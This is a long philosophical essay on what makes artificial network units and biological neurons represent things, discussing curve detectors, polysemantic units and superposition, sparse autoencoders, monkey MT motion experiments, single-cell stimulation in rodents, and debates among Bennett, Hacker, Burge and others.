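Donald Davidson described an extreme case of this kind in 1987, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) uses it to raise the question for artificial systems. Lightning hits a swamp and, purely by chance, forms a man who matches a living person molecule for molecule. This "Swampman" would behave exactly as the person does, and his brain would work in the same way. But neither evolution nor learning shaped his brain states, so on a theory that bases content on such a history, they would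 be about nothing. Many people find it hard to accept that Swampman could discuss the weather without having any thoughts about it.

The curve-unit equivalent of Swampman would be a unit in a network whose random weights happened to match InceptionV1's exactly. Theories of content differ on which of the three units could represent curves.

| What gives a unit its content | Trained unit | Hand-written copy | Accidental duplicate |
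|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution or training | possible | impossible | impossible |
| Evolution, training or design | possible | possible | impossible |
| Present causal role | possible | possible, if later units use it | possible, if later units use it |

If design counts, the case for calling the copy a curve detector is simpler than the case for the original, because someone intended only the copy to detect curves. Training favoured the original unit only for whatever it contributed to naming dogs and cars, and its weak responses to straight edges and corners may have been part of that contribution. Its training history is therefore clearer evidence that it has some function than that its function is only to detect curves.

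Olah's copy has trouble with textures. Suppose it doesn't respond to the curved edge of a furry ear. That is a failure if its function is to detect curves, but not if Olah wrote it only to show how the trained units handle plain drawings. The weights and outputs are the same in both cases, so whether this is an error depends only on the copy's history, specifically the purpose for which Olah designed it.

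On theories that consider only a unit's present causal role, the copy's connections matter but its origin does not. The trained unit's output affects units for circles and spirals, which affect the network's answer, while the copy's output went into the researchers' comparison. If someone installed the copy in InceptionV1, later units would process its outputs exactly as they process the original's. A defender of these theories could then say that the copy represented plain curves as well as the original did. But it is hard to explain on these theories what would make an output wrong, because a unit's present causal role includes its misfires.

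Landau and Keren take an intermediate answer from Nicholas Shea's 2018 book on representation. Shea accepts that Swampman's brain states would have no settled content at first. They would gain content as Swampman dealt with his surroundings, learned from feedback and came to rely on behaviour that succeeded. Shea also allows functions to come from design, so the hand-written unit could have content from the start.

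On Shea's account, the accidental duplicate could acquire content from learning only if someone trained it further. Without that training it would get no feedback, even if it sorted a million photographs correctly. If training resumed, its weights would hardly change, because they already work, but its states could then begin to represent things. The training would still have altered any unit that worked badly. Evolution works in a similar way when it preserves a useful trait that it no longer changes.

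Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, had already argued that a network's content depends partly on how it developed. He considers three possible reasons for attributing content to anything, and argues that two of them favour a role for history and the third is compatible with one. He grants that a theory could leave out history, but thinks that we would then have less reason to speak of content at all. This is a fair challenge to anyone who would treat the accidental duplicate exactly like the original. We can predict what both will do from their weights, and for the duplicate there is nothing further to explain, since its weights suit curves only by luck.

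### What similar activity leaves unproved

Landau and Keren argue mainly against a bolder claim about similarity between networks, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. Under this hypothesis, different AI models develop increasingly similar representations as they improve, because they all approximate one underlying reality. To measure this similarity, researchers give two models the same inputs. For each pair of inputs, x_i and x_j, they calculate how similarly each model responds to the two, written K_f(x_i, x_j) for the first model and K_g(x_i, x_j) for the second. The models are aligned if these two sets of similarities match. Huh and colleagues found that alignment rises as models get bigger and better, even between models that handle different kinds of data.

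Landau and Keren accept the ordinary use of "representation" in machine learning, where it means an internal encoding that a model can use. But they object that alignment can't show what the encodings are about. If two networks both respond to cows at night as they do to horses, their activity for those pictures will match perfectly, but the match doesn't show that either network has made a mistake. To claim that the encodings are about something, researchers must identify which states carry the content, explain how those states contribute to success and failure at a task, and show what they cause inside the model.

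Curve units appear in several image-recognition networks that different researchers trained separately, including AlexNet and VGG19. Olah and colleagues call their own evidence for such convergence anecdotal, so it does not establish that the networks have all learned to detect a real feature of the world. The hand-written units respond much as InceptionV1's do, but only because their author learned from InceptionV1 how to build them, so that similarity is not evidence of independent discovery.

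Some of the reported alignment may also be accidental. Landau and Keren cite a 2026 paper in which Gröger and colleagues proved that chance correlations become more numerous as models grow. When they corrected for this, many of the alignment effects disappeared, leaving a more modest agreement in local structure that matters for particular tasks.

### Cat faces, car fronts and cat legs

Unit 4e:55, much later in InceptionV1, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. When Olah and colleagues generated pictures that excited the unit, they got whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature". Researchers call such a unit polysemantic, which means "having several meanings". There are at least three views of what its output could represent.

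One view is that the unit means "cat face, car front or cat leg". Either-or content seemed like a defect in a theory of the frog, because it made snapping at a pellet a correct response instead of a mistake. It is easier to defend here, because InceptionV1 has to recognise both cats and cars, so training could have favoured both responses, whereas a frog gains nothing by snapping at pellets. The weakness of this view is that the either-or content is not itself useful to the network, since none of its categories consists of cats and cars. The unit's output is useful only in combination with the outputs of other units that tell the two apart.

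A later unit has a single fixed weight for 4e:55, so a given output from 4e:55 adds the same amount to the later unit's total whether it came from a cat or a car. Context can make a difference only through the other units that contribute to the total. This complicates the view that 4e:55 means different things in different contexts, as "bat" does at a zoo and at a cricket match, because people interpret the word itself differently in the two places.

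On the third view, the unit means nothing by itself. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a woman named Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network has given her a credit score of 550. Lucie points to a unit in the middle of the network and asks what its output, 13,483, means about her. The bank answers that no single unit's output means anything, and that only the network as a whole provides information. Lucie is sceptical, and the curve units suggest that she is right to be, because some units in the middle of a network do have an identifiable function. A group of units might also have one even when no single unit in it does.

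### Six things in four units

Olah and colleagues found a clue to why units like 4e:55 exist. In one layer of InceptionV1, a unit just for cars responds to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads this information over several units that seem to be mainly for dogs. The researchers call this superposition and suggest that it lets a network store more features than it has units, as long as the features rarely occur together.

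A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose a layer has four units, u1 to u4, with outputs of 0 or 1, and each kind of object turns on two of them.

| Object | Units that are on |
|---|---|
| Dog | u1, u2 |
| Car | u1, u3 |
| Cat | u1, u4 |
| Cup | u2, u3 |
| Chair | u2, u4 |
| Boat | u3, u4 |

A later unit can detect dogs by computing ReLU(u1 + u2 − 1). This is 1 for a dog and 0 for the other five kinds of object, because none of them turns on both u1 and u2. Similar units can detect the rest, so the layer stores six kinds of object in four units, although each unit responds to three of them. Larger layers can store far more kinds per unit, because a layer of n units has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n.

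The drawback appears when a photograph contains both a dog and a boat. All four units are then on, so all six later units output 1, as if the photograph also contained a car, a cat, a cup and a chair. This error occurs without any interference from an experimenter. u1 is on because there is a dog, and u3 is on because there is a boat, so if u1 means "dog, car or cat" and u3 means "car, cup or boat", both are correct. The mistake about the car arises only when the later unit for cars combines them.

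This is a good reason to think that "car" is the content of the pair and not of either unit. Someone who defends either-or contents for single units can say that the pair also isn't wrong, and that the first false state is the later unit's output. But then the single units have contents that are nearly always true and explain little about the network's mistakes.

The example also makes the problem slightly too easy, because it uses six later units to read four earlier ones, which saves no units. *Compressed Computation* (2025) points out that networks have to compute with features as well as store them, and that they have a limited number of units to do it with. The later layers may therefore have to be packed too. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them has to serve 25 pairs of meanings at once. A researcher who follows packed features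 forward, hoping to reach units with one meaning each, may not find any until the network's final answers.

### A horse, or a cow at night

An unexpected response may be an error rather than a second meaning. Suppose a network state occurs whenever a photograph shows a horse, and also for some cows at night. We could say that the state means "horse" and misrepresents the cows, or that it means "horse or cow at night" and is always correct. This is the disjunction problem again, and it matters in practice because researchers often look for a state that occurs when, and only when, horses are present. A state that represented horses, but sometimes wrongly, would fail that test and might look polysemantic.

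Teleosemantics can be applied here by looking at which responses training favoured. When a network answers "horse" to a photograph labelled "cow", back-propagation adjusts the weights to make that answer less likely, whereas photographs of horses lead to adjustments that make it more likely. If the network's "horse" state still occurs for a few cows, it does so despite training. In contrast, 4e:55 presumably kept its response to car fronts because that response helped the network to recognise cars. Two states with equally mixed responses could therefore differ, because some of one state's responses could be errors while the other state has two functions.

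This difference should also show up in an experiment. Switching off the horse state only for photographs of cows at night should improve the network's answers, while switching off 4e:55 only for photographs of cars should make them worse. Researchers wouldn't need a record of the training to run this test, but they would already need to know which answers are right.

This approach has several difficulties. Training corrects the whole network's answer, not any one unit's. A network could recognise horses perfectly using units that each respond to an odd mixture, such as horses, cows at night, submarines and tarantula legs, if later layers combined enough of them in the right way. A unit's response to a cow at night would then not be a mistake. And if the training photographs included no cows at night, training neither encouraged nor discouraged that response.

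Another suggestion is to count a state as mistaken when the predictions it leads to are wrong. If someone expects to see a horse when they switch on a light, and sees a cow, they were wrong. If they expected either animal, their earlier state may have meant only "horse or cow at night". This is close to Bickhard's account, and it works well for a person, who can switch on the light. But a network that only sorts photographs doesn't predict what the next photograph will show, so it has no such expectation that could turn out to be wrong.

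The remaining standard is the training labels, which people wrote. The network is wrong about the cow by their standard, which may not be the network's own. The problem is clearer in a language model that has learned only to predict text. If the writer of a passage believes the earth is flat, the model may predict the next words very well by continuing the false claim. Whether anything in the model misrepresents the earth depends on whether its states are about the earth or about what people write.

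### Units, directions or curved shapes

If the content often belongs to groups of units, researchers need a way to find the right groups. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, reviews the evidence that single units represent concepts and finds it weak. He requires that a unit representing a concept be active when the concept applies, and that removing or changing the unit affect what the network does with the concept.

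On the first requirement, Freiesleben examines a 2017 study by David Bau and colleagues, who compared the area of a picture where a unit was active with the area that people had marked as, say, an airplane. They divided the overlap by the total area the two covered. If each covers 100 pixels and they share 46, the score is 46/154, or about 30 per cent. The best units that Bau and colleagues displayed scored no higher than this, and a unit needed only 4 per cent to count as a detector, which two 100-pixel areas reach by sharing 8 pixels. In one network, up to 37 units counted as airplane detectors.

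On the second requirement, a later study found that removing units reduced accuracy on the relevant category by about 8 per cent on average, though by 50 per cent in one extreme case. This suggests that the function belongs to the group of units. It doesn't show that the individual units do nothing, since if 37 units share a function, the others can compensate for the loss of one. Freiesleben also cites experiments in which discouraging units from specialising in one category sometimes improved a network's performance.

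Most researchers who look for groups of units look for directions, which are weighted combinations of units like those in the rotated sameness network. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions chosen from a long list. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* describes how Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used one in 2023 to break down the activity of 512 units in a small language model into over 4,000 directions, or features. These included features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human judge rated units and features without knowing which were which, and found the features much easier to interpret.

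Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied the method to the curve units. Cammarata and colleagues had found gaps between the orientations that the ten units preferred. Gorton found additional curve detectors that filled most of these gaps, each of them a direction across several units. Some units that researchers had been unable to interpret contributed to interpretable features.

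Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, argue that single directions break up the curves too, just more finely than single units do. Their method looks for small blocks of directions. A block's overall activity shows whether something is present, and the pattern within the block shows which variety of it is present. In InceptionV1, they found one block that is active for curves at every orientation. As a curve turns through an angle θ, the block's activity traces a closed loop, which is approximately

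m(θ) = Σ (a_ω cos ωθ + b_ω sin ωθ), for ω = 1, 2 and 3,

where a_ω and b_ω are fixed lists of numbers. The first term repeats every 360 degrees, the second every 180 and the third every 120. They account for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variation, or 89 per cent in all. The second term is the same for a curve and for that curve turned upside down, which may explain why some curve units respond to both.

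On this account, each of the ten original units responds to orientations close to its own, like one of ten marks around a compass, but the network encodes orientation as a continuous quantity that no single unit carries. The researchers found similar results in DINOv3, a much newer vision network. The average block used about three dimensions, even when they allowed it 16. One block tracked the brightness of a scene as they moved an artificial sun around twelve computer models. They could also describe the network's activity in fewer bits with blocks than with single directions.

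Fel and colleagues got their clearest results on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. Blocks recovered 93 to 97 per cent of the variation in each hidden factor, while single directions recovered about 53 per cent. But the researchers had generated these data by adding together simple shapes such as circles and spheres, which is the structure their method assumes. The result shows that the method finds such structure where it exists, not that real networks have it. The loop of curves also calls for caution, because enough repeating terms can describe any closed loop. The researchers therefore compared it with a random baseline and found that the curves were far from random.

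A compact description of a layer's activity is useful to researchers, but the network may not use the activity in that way. Each weight into the next layer comes from a single unit, not from a block of units. There is some evidence of such use in SDXL, an image-generating network, where Fel and colleagues could control the pictures by moving the activity along shapes they had found. The corresponding test for InceptionV1 would move the activity a quarter of the way round the loop and change nothing else. If the network uses orientation as a single quantity, its circle and spiral units should then respond as if the curve had turned by 90 degrees.

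## Motion-sensitive neurons in the monkey: does the cell perceive, or the animal?

Neuroscientists have run a test much like the one proposed for the loop of curves, but in living brains. If certain cells contribute to an animal's seeing upward movement, making them fire more should make the animal report upward movement more often. William Newsome, Kenneth Britten, Anthony Movshon, Daniel Salzman and their colleagues tested this in rhesus monkeys, in experiments they began publishing in the late 1980s. They worked on the middle temporal area, or MT, a region of the visual cortex. More than 90 per cent of its cells fire more for movement in one direction than in the opposite one, and neighbouring cells usually respond most to the same direction.

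### The moving dots

*Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes a task in which a monkey kept its eyes on a fixed point while dots flickered inside a circular window to one side. Each dot lasted a moment before another replaced it. Some of the new dots appeared a fixed distance away in one direction, and the rest appeared at random. The task's difficulty depended on the share of dots that moved together, which the researchers called the correlation. The whole pattern drifted one way at 100 per cent and only flickered at 0 per cent. Near the monkey's limit, hardly any dot took more than a step or two in the shared direction, so following a single dot didn't help. The dots then went out and two lights came on, one for each possible direction. The monkey answered by looking at one of them and got a drink if it was correct.

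To find out whether monkeys need MT for this task, the researchers destroyed two or three square millimetres of it on one side of the brain. The next day, the monkey's threshold was three to eight times as high as before, but only in the half of the visual field that the damaged side serves. It could still judge the orientation of stationary stripes there as well as before. With daily practice, it recovered within a week. Another monkey, which lost all of MT on one side, never recovered completely, but it improved after the first week, so other areas can evidently perform part of MT's function.

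### One cell's accuracy and the monkey's

The researchers calculated how well someone could judge the direction of motion from a cell's firing, since a cell can't answer a question. They imagined a partner for each cell, identical except that it preferred the opposite direction. The rule is to choose the cell's preferred direction when n − a is above zero, where n and a are the numbers of impulses from the cell and its partner during a trial. This rule is a threshold unit with the same weights, 1 and −1, as the toy unit ReLU(x1 − x2).

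The partner was imaginary, so the researchers used the real cell's responses to movement in the opposite direction as the partner's responses. Suppose the cell fired 30 and 40 times on two trials with movement in its preferred direction, and 20 and 35 times on two trials with movement the other way. If each number from the first set is paired with each from the second, the first number is larger in three of the four pairs, so the rule would be right 75 per cent of the time.

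The researchers then compared these percentages with the monkey's own answers on the same trials. Britten, Shadlen and colleagues (1992), in *The Analysis of Visual Motion*, fitted both sets of results with a curve of the form

p = 1 − 0.5 exp[−(c/α)^β],

where p is the probability of a correct answer, c is the correlation, α is the threshold and β sets how steep the curve is. When c equals α, p is 1 − 0.5/e, or about 82 per cent, which is how the team defined the threshold. For one cell, α was 4.4 per cent and β was 1.30, while the monkey's figures were 6.1 per cent and 1.17. If 3.2 per cent of the dots moved together, the curves give 74 per cent correct for the cell and 69 per cent for the monkey. Statistically, the two sets of results were indistinguishable.

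This cell was typical. Across 216 cells in three monkeys, the cell's threshold was on average 1.19 times the monkey's, and for 109 of the cells the two curves did not differ significantly. A few cells did much better than the animal, including one with a threshold of 4.7 per cent when the monkey's was 13.0.

The comparison favoured the cells, since the researchers matched the position, size, speed and direction of the dots to whichever cell they were recording. The 82 per cent figure also depends on more than the cell's firing, because it assumes an imaginary partner cell, a rule for comparing the two and a computer that counts impulses without error. Britten and colleagues remark that the monkey could do considerably better if it could monitor its best cells as their computer did. So the cell's firing contains enough information to match the monkey's performance, but the researchers supplied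 the step that turns this information into an answer.

It may seem odd that the monkey did no better than one of its cells, when it could average thousands of them. But averaging helps only if the cells' random variations are independent. If each of n cells has noise with a standard deviation of σ, and the correlation between the noise in any two of them is r, their average has a standard deviation of

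σ √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) r).

If one cell's response has standard deviation σ, the average of 100 independent cells has a standard deviation of 0.1σ. If the correlation r between cells is 0.2, that rises to 0.46σ, and adding more cells can't bring it below about 0.45σ. So the monkey's accuracy could come from a few independent cells or from a large pool whose noise is partly shared, and the thresholds alone don't show which.

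### When the cell fires more

Near threshold, a monkey gives different answers to the same display on different trials, and a cell's firing varies too. In *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons*, Britten, Newsome and colleagues used the same recordings to test whether the two vary together. They took pairs of trials with the same kind of display, one in which the monkey chose the cell's preferred direction and one in which it chose the other, and calculated how often someone could tell from the firing which trial was which. This figure, the choice probability, is 0.5 if the firing is unrelated to the choice and 1 if it predicts the choice perfectly.

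The average choice probability for 299 cells in four monkeys was about 0.55. Cells fired about 7 per cent more when the monkey went on to choose the cell's preferred direction. This happened even when the correlation was zero, so there was no right answer. Only about a quarter of the cells individually had a choice probability significantly different from 0.5.

A choice probability of 0.55 is much lower than we would expect if one cell's firing determined what the monkey saw. The researchers concluded that the monkey probably pools signals from many cells. A cell that doesn't contribute to the decision could still have a choice probability above 0.5 if it shares noise with cells that do. The decision might also affect the cell's firing. *Sensory and Choice Responses in MT Distinct from Motion Encoding* reports large signals in MT that are related to the task and to the monkey's choice but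 don't directly affect how well the monkey performs. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* traces such signals to more than one source. Recording from a cell therefore can't show that the monkey uses that cell's signals.

### Changing the monkey's answer

Stimulation avoids this problem because the experimenter decides when the cells fire. On half the trials, Newsome's group passed a weak current through an electrode in MT for as long as the dots were on. The current directly excited cells within about 85 micrometres of the tip, most of which probably responded best to the same direction of motion.

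The experimenters stimulated 62 sites in three monkeys. The current significantly changed the monkeys' answers at 30 sites, and at 29 of these it made them choose the cells' preferred direction more often. At one site, it had the same effect as making another 7.7 per cent of the dots move in that direction, and at another site, 20.1 per cent. Two sites a quarter of a millimetre apart had opposite preferred directions, and stimulating them pushed the monkey's answers in opposite directions.

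The current most likely changed the evidence about motion, rather than simply making the monkey move its eyes. The lights were in different places for different sites, and the current had little or no effect when the dots were outside the area to which the cells responded. *Linking neural population formatting to function* supports this with a newer experiment in which monkeys could report intermediate directions. When the researchers stimulated MT, the monkeys reported a direction between that of the dots and the cells' preferred direction. When they stimulated part of the prefrontal cortex, the monkeys reported sometimes one direction and sometimes the other. MT cells seem to add to a running average, while prefrontal cells are closer to the decision.

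Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018), in *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, tried the opposite intervention, using light to suppress small groups of MT cells. This shifted both the monkeys' judgements and their confidence in them, but the effect was temporary. Like the recovery from small lesions, its fading suggests that a monkey can come to rely on other cells.

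Groups of MT cells represent the direction of motion by the strictest of Baker and colleagues' three levels, which requires evidence from interventions. The evidence is better than for most artificial units, because stimulating the cells with electrical current changed what a whole animal reported about the world. It doesn't show that a single MT cell represents the direction of motion, since nobody knows how many cells the current excited.

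### A single cell in a rat

In 2008, Arthur Houweling and Michael Brecht reported stimulating single cells in rats. They first trained the rats to respond when a weak current passed through the barrel cortex, which receives signals from the whiskers. They then used a fine electrode placed against one cell to make it fire a short burst. The rats responded more often on these trials than on trials without stimulation. On average, stimulating the cell produced a response on about 5 per cent of trials, though the effect varied a good deal. Cells that seemed to be inhibitory had larger and more variable effects than excitatory ones.

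Not every cell has such an effect. Voigt, Brecht and Houweling (2008), in *Behavioral detectability of single-cell stimulation in the ventral posterior medial nucleus*, did the same in the thalamus, which relays signals from the whiskers to the cortex. They added about 18 impulses to a cell's usual two or three, and the rats responded no more often than without stimulation. Yet one would expect a thalamic cell to have a larger effect than a cortical one, because each whisker has only about 250 cells in that part of the thalamus but about 10,000 in its column of cortex.

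In *Single-cell stimulation in barrel cortex influences psychophysical detection performance*, Borst and Houweling (2018) stimulated single cells while rats tried to notice a real but barely detectable touch. Stimulating one apparently inhibitory cell improved the rats' detection. Stimulating one excitatory cell usually made no difference, except for a few cells deep in the cortex that already responded strongly to whisker movements.

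Newer methods let researchers make chosen cells fire by shining light on them, and count how many do. In *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues (2020) trained mice to lick when cells in their barrel cortex were activated this way. The mice could detect activity in about 14 cells, and activating more than about 37 did not improve their performance. They needed fewer cells as they learned the task.

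It isn't clear what these mice perceived, if anything. The researchers chose cells that light could activate, not cells that responded to a particular touch, and rewarded the mice for noticing any such activity. A lick shows that the activity affected the mouse, but not that the cells had a content the mouse understood. Marshel and colleagues (2019) come closer to showing content. They trained mice to tell vertical from horizontal bars, then removed the bars and stimulated cells that preferred one orientation. The mice responded as they had to bars of that orientation, and the surrounding activity resembled what real bars produced. About 20 cells, and sometimes fewer, were enough, according to Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News' *Literal window into the brain shows how to induce illusions in mice*.

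A more recent result makes the role of individual cells less certain. Bounds and Adesnik (2024), in *Network influence determines the impact of cortical ensembles on stimulus detection*, activated different groups of cells in the visual cortex of mice while the mice tried to detect a visual stimulus. Activating the cells most sensitive to the stimulus changed the mice's behaviour no more than activating random groups, although the researchers had expected it to have the most influence. A group's effect on behaviour depended instead on how much it changed activity in the rest of the network. They argue that later areas add up the activity of the visual cortex without giving extra weight to the most informative cells. If so, a cell may carry excellent information that the animal hardly uses, at least in a simple detection task.

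The effect also depends on what the animal is doing. *The influence of cortical activity on perception depends on behavioral state* reports that stimulating visual cells helped mice detect faint patterns but made them worse at detecting strong ones. When the mice were not engaged in the task, the stimulation had neither effect.

### Does it make sense to say that a cell sees?

In all these experiments, the monkeys, rats and mice did the reporting. The monkey, not its MT cells, looked at a light and wanted a drink. Yet scientists have often described such cells as knowing or seeing things. In 1977, for instance, the physiologist Colin Blakemore wrote that we seem driven to say that cells tuned to features of the world have knowledge.

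Max Bennett, a neuroscientist, and Peter Hacker, a philosopher, quote Blakemore's remark in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003) as an example of what they call the mereological fallacy. Mereology is the study of parts and wholes, and the fallacy is to ascribe to a part of an animal something that makes sense only for the whole animal. Following Ludwig Wittgenstein, they argue that we say an animal sees because it looks at things, follows them with its eyes, reaches for them and avoids bumping into them. They argue that nothing a cell does would count as seeing, or as trying to see and failing. Bennett and Hacker therefore think that "the cell sees movement" is meaningless rather than false, and that "the cell is blind" is meaningless too.

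They accept that some descriptions can be true of both a whole and its parts, as when a man and his arm are both sunburnt. But an aeroplane flies and its engine doesn't, and they think that "sees", like "flies", applies only to the whole.

Daniel Dennett replied that ascribing simplified mental capacities to parts of a brain is a legitimate way to explain the whole. We can explain how a monkey judges motion by dividing the job among parts that each do something similar but simpler, and then dividing those jobs again until a part only has to compare two numbers. This doesn't require believing that the parts see as monkeys do. Bennett and Hacker object that a mental term applied to a part in this simplified sense explains nothing, because we understand the term only from its use for whole animals.

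In *Pieces of Mind* (2018), the philosopher Carrie Figdor defends a bolder reply, that scientists often mean such words literally and may be right to. She argues that ordinary use doesn't settle what a word can apply to once science has found a better way to identify the phenomenon. If the same mathematical model describes decisions in people and flies, for example, that is evidence that flies really decide, and the same may be true of neurons.

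The same formula describes the performance of the MT cell and the monkey, but the cell's curve includes the researchers' rule for turning counts of impulses into answers. Without that rule, the cell has a firing rate but no percentage correct. The shared formula supports saying that the cell's firing discriminates between directions, in the sense that someone could use it to tell them apart, but not that the cell judges which direction it was.

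Bennett and Hacker's argument is less effective against the claim that a cell represents something. Maps and fuel gauges represent things without behaving like animals, so a cell need not behave like an animal to represent movement. Bennett and Hacker allow scientists to speak of representation if they mean only that the cell's firing correlates with a feature of the world. They object that scientists shift from this sense to a richer one.

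### What scientists say they mean

To test how scientists use the word "represent", Luis Favela and Edouard Machery asked 736 psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers to read short descriptions of experiments and rate, on a scale of 1 to 7, whether brain activity represented a stimulus, was about it or carried information about it. One study varied whether the activity was in a single neuron or a population, and another varied how specific the activity was to one kind of stimulus (Favela and Machery, 2024, *Precis of “Investigating the Concept of Representation”*).

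Paul Middlebrooks hosted a discussion of the results, *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?* (2025). In it, Favela says that participants tended to choose answers near the middle of the range. Machery adds that neuroscientists had no firm expectations about the scale at which representations occur, so the survey doesn't support a rule that single cells do or don't have them. Participants were also very reluctant to say that the brain misrepresents. They would not say, for example, that a brain misrepresents a house as a face if it responds to the house as it does to a face. Favela and Machery conclude that the scientists' concept doesn't distinguish representations, which can be wrong, from natural signs such as smoke, which indicates fire but can't be wrong about it.

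Middling answers are hard to interpret, however. *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (2023), a commentary on the survey, notes that participants saw only short descriptions of brain activity. A careful scientist might choose 4 because the description leaves out what the rest of the brain does with the activity. Rosa Cao, a philosopher who took part in the discussion, also doubts that the survey captured the ways researchers confidently use the word. Still, the reluctance to speak of misrepresentation is a problem for anyone who defends the word as a technical term with a settled meaning. If the technical meaning doesn't allow for error, it comes close to the correlation that Bennett and Hacker were already willing to accept.

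### Size at two distances

Tyler Burge agrees with Bennett and Hacker that the whole animal perceives, but unlike them he thinks states inside the animal represent the world. He uses constancy, such as size constancy, to distinguish perception from registration.

A small object of height s at a distance d takes up a visual angle of roughly s/d radians. A cup 10 centimetres tall takes up 5.7 degrees at one metre and 2.9 degrees at two. A vase 20 centimetres tall at two metres also takes up 5.7 degrees. Suppose one sensor responds to anything that takes up about 5.7 degrees, and a visual system can also estimate size.

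| Object | Visual angle | Does the sensor respond? | Size estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm cup at 1 m | 5.7° | yes | 10 cm |
| The same cup at 2 m | 2.9° | no | 10 cm |
| 20 cm vase at 2 m | 5.7° | yes | 20 cm |

The sensor treats the near cup and the far vase alike, and it treats the same cup differently when it moves away. It registers a feature of the image. To get the sizes right, the visual system must combine the angle with an estimate of distance, for instance from how far the two eyes turn inwards. If d̂ is that estimate, the estimated size is

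ŝ = θd̂.

This also means the visual system can be wrong when no part of it is damaged. If someone looks at the near cup through lenses that make it seem two metres away, d̂ is twice what it should be and the cup looks 20 centimetres tall. The visual system has done its usual calculation on the usual kind of signals, but it is wrong about the cup. Burge holds that perception begins with constancy because a system that has constancy separates what is due to the object from what is due to the viewing conditions, so its states can be right or wrong about the object itself.

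### The MT cell and two artificial units

The monkeys in the dot task had to keep their eyes still, so their success doesn't show whether MT cells track the movement of objects or only of their images on the retina. These movements can differ when the eyes move. If a monkey's eyes follow a bird, the bird's image stays nearly still while the image of the trees sweeps backwards. Naoko Inaba and colleagues reported in 2007 that MT cells mostly responded to the movement of the image, whereas many cells in the neighbouring area MST responded to the object's movement in space.

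Some MT cells respond to more than the simplest features of the image. When two sets of stripes slide over each other in different directions, people see a single plaid moving in a third direction. Movshon and colleagues found in 1985 that some MT cells respond to the direction of the plaid, while others respond to the separate stripes. But the plaid's direction is still a direction in the image. By Burge's test, a typical MT cell registers motion and contributes to a system that perceives it.

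An artificial unit could respond to dogs at any size by outputting the largest value from three earlier units, which respond to dogs that are 50, 100 and 200 pixels tall. This unit lacks size constancy, even though its response doesn't change as the dog's image grows, because it doesn't track the dog's size and gives the same output for a puppy and a Great Dane. One could say that it tracks the dog's shape instead. Burge can answer that responding to any of three patterns is different from working out which features of the image are due to the dog and which to its distance, though the exact boundary between the two is hard to draw.

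An artificial unit can pass the test for size more directly. Since the logarithm of θd is log θ + log d, a threshold unit that receives log θ and log d as inputs can compute

y = H(log θ + log d − log 0.15).

This is an ordinary unit with two weights of 1 and a bias. With θ in radians and d in metres, it outputs 0 for the cup at either distance and 1 for the vase, because only the vase is taller than 15 centimetres. If it receives the wrong distance, it can classify the cup as tall.

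This is the most serious difficulty for constancy as a mark of perception, because hardly anyone would say that a weighted sum of two numbers perceives the height of a cup. Burge can reply that constancy marks perception only in an animal that uses it to guide what the whole animal does. That seems reasonable, and it would explain why the toad's size-sensitive tectal cells don't perceive either. But then constancy alone doesn't separate perception from registration. We also need to know what makes something a perceiver, and a robot that steers around tall objects using this unit would be hard to classify.

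Constancy also comes in degrees. People seen from the top of a tall building look tiny, because human size constancy fails at great distances. An animal might have size constancy over only a few centimetres, or have constancy for size but not for colour. Burge can say that such animals perceive some properties and only register others, but since constancy varies by degree, there is little reason to expect perception to have a sharp beginning.

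Egan could also treat "it sees that the cup is 10 centimetres tall" as a gloss on multiplying an angle by a distance. Burge's appeal to the practice of vision scientists is a better reply for people and monkeys than for the two-input unit, where the multiplication seems to be the whole explanation.

### From neural to mental representation

Even a signal that tracks real objects might not be something the animal thinks with. Kevin Mitchell, a neurogeneticist, makes this distinction in The Transmitter's *When do neural representations give rise to mental representations?*. A simple reflex, such as blinking at a bright light, needs only a signal that triggers the response. A neural representation makes information available to other parts of the brain, as cells early in the visual system do. A mental representation is an element of cognition, which the animal can combine with information from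 its other senses and from memory to decide what to do.

Mitchell asks when an animal would need mental representations. Reflexes are enough when a stimulus always calls for the same response. When threats and opportunities compete and keep changing, the animal needs a common system for weighing them, which should work with objects rather than with the light that reaches the eye. What an animal can think about depends on its senses and on how much it processes their signals. A nematode worm can't think about distant objects because it can't detect them, and a lamprey can't think about types of objects because its brain has too few stages of processing to categorize them.

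This does more to explain why an animal might have mental representations than what makes a particular state one. Mitchell says that the circuits that interpret neural representations respond to the meaning of a pattern across many cells, not to its details. But the sameness network did something similar when its next layer responded only to the sum of two units, and few people would say that layer grasps a meaning. Mitchell's stronger requirement, that information from many sources be combined in one place and guide flexible behaviour, describes an animal, or at least a large part of a brain.

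By this standard, the monkey could think about the direction of the dots, since it must connect that direction with a light and a drink. It could not think about the number of impulses from one MT cell, because that number probably reaches the rest of the brain only as part of a total. The rats that responded to a single cell are not a clear exception. On the few trials when the cell made a difference, the rat may have felt something in its whiskers, but it had no way to tell that one cell was responsible.

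## The single brain cell as a subject of experience

Bennett and Hacker would say that the monkey saw the dots and that it makes no sense to say its cells did. Jonathan Edwards, an immunologist at University College London, takes nearly the opposite view. He thinks the experiences people talk about occur in individual nerve cells, in many of them at once, and that the brain as a whole has none, which would mean that some units do perceive.

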